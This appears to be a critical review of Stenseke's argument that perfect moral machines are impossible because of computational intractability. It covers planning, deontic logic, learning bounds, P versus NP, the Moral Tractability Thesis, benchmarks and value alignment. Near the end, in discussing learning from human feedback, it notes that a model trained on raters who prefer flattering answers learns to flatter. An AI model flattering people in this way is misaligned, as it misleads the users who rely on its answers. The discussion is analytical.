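These results are about finding good rules, a problem that people following an existing rule don't have to solve. A driver can stop at a red light without computing an equilibrium. Equilibria are also an imperfect model of deontology. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual betrayal, which a Kantian wouldn't accept as a duty.

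Less computing power can even make people behave better. If two players know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times, each has reason to betray the other in the last round. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players have too little memory to count the rounds. Stenseke takes such results as some support for simple moral rules, which may help agents cooperate when their abilities are limited.

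### Moral logic and moral words

Machine ethicists often write rules in deontic logic, which has symbols for obligation and permission. One standard principle is that if you ought to make sure A implies B, and you ought to do A, then you ought to do B. Many deontic logics extend modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In several standard modal systems, deciding whether a formula is true in every model is PSPACE-complete. Adding operators for the effects of programs makes such problems EXPTIME-complete, so they provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Satisfiability is undecidable for one logic of agents "seeing to it" that something happens.

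A machine may not need to answer such general questions. Checking whether a modal formula holds in one state of a given model takes only linear time. Stenseke also cites a tractable defeasible deontic logic, in which rules can have exceptions. The trade-off is that it can express only simple obligations and permissions, such as "you must pay", but not a single obligation to pay or apologise.

Moral rules also contain words like "cruel" and "generous", whose meaning people dispute. Stenseke considers a sceptical argument based on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs compute, such as accepting at most three inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has it. He concludes by analogy that as long as people disagree about moral terms, "there can never be a decidable moral language".

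This doesn't follow. Suppose one person calls every lie wrong, while another excuses lies that spare someone's feelings. Each can judge a lie immediately from a description that includes its purpose. Both use decidable procedures, yet they disagree. Rice's theorem is about predicting the behaviour of arbitrary programs, which neither of them has to do.

Rice's theorem implies that no general test can determine whether any given program will ever issue a forbidden command. But designers can restrict themselves to programs simple enough to check, such as one that looks up its answers in a finite table. Stenseke presents the argument as only one option and also discusses the view that the meaning of moral words lies in their use. However, he later includes semantics among his reasons for thinking that perfect moral machines are impossible, and the theorem doesn't support that. Disagreement about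 what moral words mean leaves designers unsure which meaning to program, whether or not each meaning is computable.

### Virtue as learning

Virtue ethics requires the right feelings and motives as well as the right acts. Stenseke thinks a full analysis would need a computational description of a human being and of human history and culture, so he analyzes only learning, which he considers a necessary part of virtue. Aristotle gave some support for this view when he observed that young people can be good at geometry but lack practical wisdom, because such wisdom takes experience.

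This leaves out most of what makes virtue ethics distinctive. A program could learn to recognise courageous acts without having any fear to overcome or caring about anyone. A machine can also learn to predict outcomes or apply duties, so the results below apply to learning in general, not just to virtue ethics.

Suppose a program has a set *H* of candidate rules for telling courageous acts from others, and one of them is correct. It sees *n* randomly chosen acts with correct labels and picks any rule that fits them all. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction *ε* of the time fits one random example with probability less than 1 − *ε*, and fits all *n* with probability less than (1 − *ε*)^*n*, which is at most *e*^(−*εn*). There are at most |*H*| such bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |*H*| × *e*^(−*εn*). To keep this chance below *δ*, it is enough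 to have

*n* = (1/*ε*) ln(|*H*|/*δ*).

With a million candidate rules and *ε* = *δ* = 0.05, this gives 20 × ln(20,000,000), or about 337 examples. With a billion candidates it gives 475, so multiplying the number of rules by a thousand adds only 138 examples.

A small number of examples doesn't guarantee that the program can find a rule that fits them. The table shows this for acts described by 20 yes-or-no features, again with *ε* = *δ* = 0.05.

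| Form of the rule | Candidate rules | Examples that suffice | Finding a rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list of required and excluded features | 3.5 billion | 500 | easy |
| Two such lists, where matching either is enough | up to 1.2 × 10^19 | 939 | NP-hard in general |
| Any rule at all | 2^1,048,576 | 14.5 million | easy, by memorising |

For a single list, the program can start by requiring and excluding everything, then drop each condition that a courageous example violates. If the program must state its answer as two lists, no comparably fast method works unless P = NP. This case becomes easy if the program can use other forms, but some richer kinds of rule remain hard to learn in any form if standard assumptions in cryptography hold.

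The last row of the table shows why learning needs assumptions. Twenty features describe only 1,048,576 different situations, which is fewer than the number of examples the bound requires. If any rule might be correct, the examples give the program no information about situations it hasn't seen.

The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this point. Stenseke illustrates it with a program that predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy. There are eight possible sequences. Whatever the program predicts, it gets all three days right in one sequence, two days right in three sequences, one day right in three sequences, and no days right in one sequence. If all eight are equally likely, every program is right half the time on average. A program can do better only if some sequences are more likely than others and it relies on correct assumptions about which ones.

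Stenseke accepts that this rules out only a universal learner, one that would succeed in any possible world. He also admits that deep neural networks have had successes that seemed impossible a decade earlier, and that researchers have no rigorous explanation of why the networks do so well on new cases.

Stenseke concludes that the main problem for moral learning is justifying the assumptions that make it work, including the choice of goal and training data. The learning bound counts every mistake equally, so a program could meet a 5% error limit while getting all the rare life-and-death cases wrong. The bound also assumes the labels are correct. If the people who label the examples mistake recklessness for courage, the program will learn to do the same.

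## From hard problems to conclusions about machines, people and alignment

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He lists eight sources of difficulty, from planning and causal prediction to logic and learning, but he doesn't set the argument out in steps. It seems to need four claims:

1. To follow a moral theory perfectly, a machine has to solve the problems the theory poses, such as finding the best plan.
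2. It has to solve them exactly, in every case and in a reasonable time.
3. These problems are intractable or undecidable.
4. No physical machine can avoid the limits that apply to Turing machines.

Earlier writers on machine ethics, such as Miles Brundage in 2014, reached similar conclusions less formally, as Stenseke acknowledges.

### What the hardness results assume

Stenseke mistakenly says that the conclusion holds if P ≠ NP is true and the Extended Church–Turing Thesis is false. According to this thesis, a Turing machine can simulate any physical computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. If it were false, some physical device might quickly solve problems that take a Turing machine exponential time, and the hardness results wouldn't apply to that device. So the argument works only if the thesis, or something close to it, is true.

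The argument should rest on something close to the thesis rather than the thesis itself, which quantum computers make doubtful. In theory they can factor large numbers in polynomial time, and nobody has published a way to do that on an ordinary computer. But few computer scientists expect quantum computers to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Aaronson keeps a warning at the top of his blog that they don't solve hard problems instantly by trying every solution in parallel. They can reduce a blind search to roughly the square root of its size. If a quantum computer could query an oracle about plans made from 60 acts, it would need about a billion queries instead of a billion billion. With 120 acts, even the quantum computer would need about a billion billion. The argument therefore only has to assume that no physical machine solves these particular problems in polynomial time.

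The hardness results also differ in which unproven conjectures they need.

| What the result assumes | Examples |
|---|---|
| No unproven conjecture | Finding the best plan by asking an oracle, when values follow no pattern; endless decisions with a partly hidden state; some logics of action; decisions by a team whose members each see part of the situation |
| P ≠ PSPACE | A limited number of decisions with a partly hidden state; checking a plan against a utilitarian principle |
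| P ≠ NP | Finding the best plan when acts clash in pairs; finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff |
| Stronger conjectures | Finding any Nash equilibrium; learning some rich kinds of rule in any form |

The team problem is provably intractable because it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Some of those problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, for a reason that resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem. A program with exponential time can run any given polynomial-time program and output the opposite answer, so no polynomial-time program can match it on every input.

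P ≠ PSPACE follows from P ≠ NP, because PSPACE contains every problem in NP. Anyone who accepts P ≠ NP can therefore accept the first three rows of the table. The last row requires assumptions beyond those in Stenseke's conclusion. Some of the learning results, for example, depend on the security of particular codes, including the widely used RSA system.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from people or machines. About a week earlier, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported speculation that AI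 companies were holding back further results.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to *n* statements to meet a list of conditions, each mentioning at most three of the statements. According to the hypothesis, the worst cases take at least *c*^*n* steps, for some fixed *c* greater than 1. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) unexpectedly refutes this with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. OpenAI also announced a refutation. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

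The refutation doesn't undermine Stenseke's results, since running time can grow more slowly than exponentially and still faster than any polynomial. It does correct his claim, made in explaining intractability, that the running time of problems outside polynomial time grows exponentially or worse. It also makes no practical difference so far, at least in OpenAI's version. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that this algorithm still tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses. That is a 39,457-digit number, and no computer could store such an input.

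Even a proof that settled whether P = NP might change little for a working machine. If P = NP, the polynomial-time algorithm could still be too slow to use. If P ≠ NP, existing solvers and neural networks may still work well on the problems people care about, as Computational Complexity points out. Designers would still have to find out whether the cases their machine has to handle are hard.

### Does a perfect machine have to solve these problems?

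A perfect moral machine only has to follow the correct moral theory, whichever that is. The eight difficulties come from different theories and methods, so they don't all apply to the same machine. A consequentialist machine, for example, doesn't need to decide whether arbitrary formulas of deontic logic are true. A machine whose only duty is to avoid acts on a list can check each act quickly. Stenseke warns that comparisons between deontology and consequentialism depend on what one takes each theory to require. His argument is strongest against a machine that must maximise good outcomes, and much weaker against one with a short list of prohibitions.

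"Impossible" is also too strong for most of the results, because only undecidability rules out a solution however long the computer runs. The undecidable decision problem in consequentialism involves an endless series of choices, so a machine that stops after a million choices doesn't face it. That machine's problem is only intractable, so the results rule out a machine that always finds the best act in a feasible time, however large the case.

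Stenseke accepts in his discussion of limitations that real machines may never face the hardest cases. A self-driving car's overall goal is to get from one place to another safely, but its engineers divide that into tasks such as planning a path and crossing a particular junction. He says an analysis of the car's moral competence offers little insight unless it starts from what the specific car can do. The most discussed ethical issues with social robots are deception, dignity and trust, which have little to do with the problems he analyses.

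A machine might choose the best act in every case it meets, but its owners might be unable to confirm this without ruling out every alternative.

Another objection to this conclusion is that morality requires only a permissible act. Whether this makes the problem easier depends on how demanding the standard is. Suppose a flood threatens 1,000 people, and a relief plan is permissible only if it saves at least 950. Finding out whether such a plan exists is the yes-or-no version of finding the best plan, and it is NP-hard in general. If a plan only has to do no worse than inaction, the problem is easy, because doing nothing is permissible.

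Stenseke replies that the trade-off between the best result and a feasible one may itself need moral justification, and that for many of these problems even an approximate solution is intractable. The first reply is a good objection to designers who choose a margin because their software can meet it, but it doesn't rule out a justified margin. If every plan above a certain line is morally permissible, a machine that always stays above the line does nothing wrong, even if it never finds the best plan.

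One can also try to argue for impossibility directly from Turing's halting problem. A machine that reflects on its own moral reasoning might never finish, and no general test can determine in advance whether it will. But its designers can set a time limit. An ambulance's routing program can stop after half a second and take the best route found so far. The route may be bad, but the halting problem doesn't prevent the program from choosing one. If human minds are computers too, the same argument would count against human moral reasoning.

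### The Moral Tractability Thesis

The Moral Tractability Thesis is that computational tractability limits moral behaviour, moral problem-solving and moral thinking. Stenseke bases it on Iris van Rooij's 2008 Tractable Cognition Thesis, under which a theory of a mental ability is inadequate if it requires intractable computation. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people at a salad bar choose by comparing every combination of its 30 ingredients. People choose within minutes, so the theory must be wrong, at least for bars of that size.

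Under a strict version of the thesis, the mind solves only problems that take polynomial time. Van Rooij prefers to allow fixed-parameter tractable problems too, because people may cope with a hard problem as long as the feature that makes it hard stays small. Stenseke adopts this wider limit and leaves open which model of computation best fits the brain.

The inference about salads works because people do choose salads. It is much less clear that people reliably do what is right. If a moral theory demands more computation than anyone can manage, the theory may be mistaken, or people may often act wrongly. The thesis is therefore easier to defend as a claim about limits on how people make moral judgments than as a claim about limits on which judgments are correct.

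Stenseke wants to use computational tractability as a test of moral theories. He argues that if a theory aims to guide action, its problems should be tractable for the agents who follow it, and that philosophers should revise a theory that fails this test. He compares this requirement to the principle that "ought implies can" and to the philosopher Owen Flanagan's demand that a moral theory prescribe only what is possible for "creatures like us".

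But "can" has two meanings here. If a child is trapped in a vault with a six-digit code that nobody outside knows, a passer-by can dial any of the million codes, including the right one, but she can't tell which one is right. She can free the child on her first attempt in one sense but not in the other. The relief coordinator likewise can carry out the best plan but can't identify it. "Ought implies can" supports the thesis only if it means that people must be able to work out what they ought to do. Consequentialists who offer a standard of rightness rather than a decision procedure will reject that reading. Stenseke partly allows for this by applying the test only to theories that aim to guide action.

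The thesis can also help us decide whom to blame. Stenseke suggests that when someone causes harm, we ask whether they lacked a resource the situation demanded, such as time, memory or knowledge. If they lacked nothing, that is a reason to hold them responsible. Suppose the coordinator can compare one plan a second and has ten minutes. If order doesn't matter, four acts give 15 plans, which take 15 seconds to compare, so missing the best one looks careless. Twenty acts give more than a million plans, which would take 12 days to compare.

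This is a sensible way to think about blame, but complexity classes contribute little to it. They describe how work grows across all sizes of a problem, while blame concerns one person in one case and depends on whether that person had time for the steps the case needed. Someone who lacked the time can still be to blame for an earlier choice, as when a coordinator had months to prepare a flood plan and didn't bother.

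Stenseke also proposes using the thesis to guide research in moral psychology. Researchers could use it to rule out some of the methods people might be following, then test the rest. If people compare every combination of options, each extra option should double the time they take. If they consider options one at a time, each extra option should add a roughly constant amount of time. Such an experiment could show how people decide, but it wouldn't show whether they decide well.

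The most ambitious use is to look for the best moral guidance available to an agent with limited resources. Stenseke argues that if some choice has the greatest moral value, then some way of deciding achieves the most value that the agent's resources allow. He extends the idea to communities that share resources. For a machine with a fixed amount of memory, this is almost bound to be true, because it can store only finitely many programs and at least one must do as well as any other. Finding that program is much harder. Even if programs were limited to 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, there would be about 10^30 of them. The search also needs a way to score programs, so someone must first decide what counts as moral value and which situations the machine is likely to face.

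Stenseke says that his conclusions about human morality rest on speculative assumptions, and that people also rely on emotions, guilt, relationships and culture. But some of the limits don't depend on minds being computers. When the values of plans follow no pattern, a person who can learn them only by asking has to ask about every plan to be sure of finding the best one. Emotions and culture might help her choose which plans to ask about first, but they would then be giving her information about a pattern in the values.

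If minds compute, the same classes of problem are tractable for people and machines. Stenseke suggests at one point that problems intractable for humans may be tractable for machines, but this contradicts his own definition of tractability, which treats all reasonable computers alike. A machine may solve a larger case in the time available, and a nurse may have information about a patient that the machine lacks. These are good reasons to combine people and machines, but they don't change which problems are tractable.

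### Measuring and training moral machines

Stenseke concludes that developers should aim for the best behaviour possible with limited resources. What is possible varies a lot between machines. A classroom robot and a car in fast traffic need different knowledge and have very different amounts of time. On a pessimistic reading, he says, this variation shows that nobody can establish a general benchmark for moral performance. More hopefully, he suggests building benchmarks for particular domains, with the time and information specified.

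The variation makes a single moral score misleading, since a buyer can't infer much about a machine's performance in traffic from a high score in the classroom. But testers can still compare machines within a domain, even on large problems. They can choose a plan first and then write thousands of conditions that it meets. Because the plan meets every condition, they know that no other plan can meet more, although a program given only the conditions may have difficulty finding it.

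Stenseke mentions some existing benchmarks of this kind, which test how well a program finds good equilibria, reasons about probabilities and keeps regret low. Regret is the gap between what a program achieved and what the best policy would have achieved. These tests measure how well a program pursues a given goal, but they can't show that the goal is good.

That gap matters for value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. Stenseke discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training language models. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Stenseke thinks this task is almost the reverse of searching for a best plan, because a model trained on much of the internet can already produce all kinds of text, including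 harmful text, and the feedback narrows what it produces.

Human feedback is an inductive bias, an assumption of the kind that all learning needs. Stenseke wants developers to justify this assumption morally, as with the assumptions behind other moral learning. If the raters prefer flattering answers, the model will learn to flatter, and more rankings like theirs won't correct it. Stenseke compares learning from human feedback to divine command theory, the view that God's commands determine what is right, because both take the answers to moral questions as given.

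Human feedback has one computational advantage. A rater can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write either. This advantage disappears when an answer's quality depends on distant effects that the rater can't predict, and the rankings then reflect how good the answers look.

A machine can therefore go wrong by failing to compute what its values require or by having the wrong values. Suppose one relief program aims to save as many lives as possible but has time to compare only a thousand of its million plans. Another finds the best plan for protecting property but ignores people. A faster computer would help the first program but might make the second more dangerous. The complexity results concern only the first kind of failure. Even a proof that P = NP that gave us fast algorithms would not correct the second.

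The two failures can be hard to tell apart from outside, which causes trouble for machines that learn values by watching people. Stenseke mentions one such method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers people's goals from their actions. If a human coordinator saves 90 people when another plan would have saved 100, perhaps she cared about something besides the number of lives, or perhaps she never found the better plan. A program built on the assumption that she always finds the best plan will wrongly infer some other goal whenever she just ran out of time. To avoid this, it needs an estimate of how many plans she could have compared. Her choice is much better evidence of what she values if she had four possible acts and an hour to think than if she had 20 acts and ten minutes.
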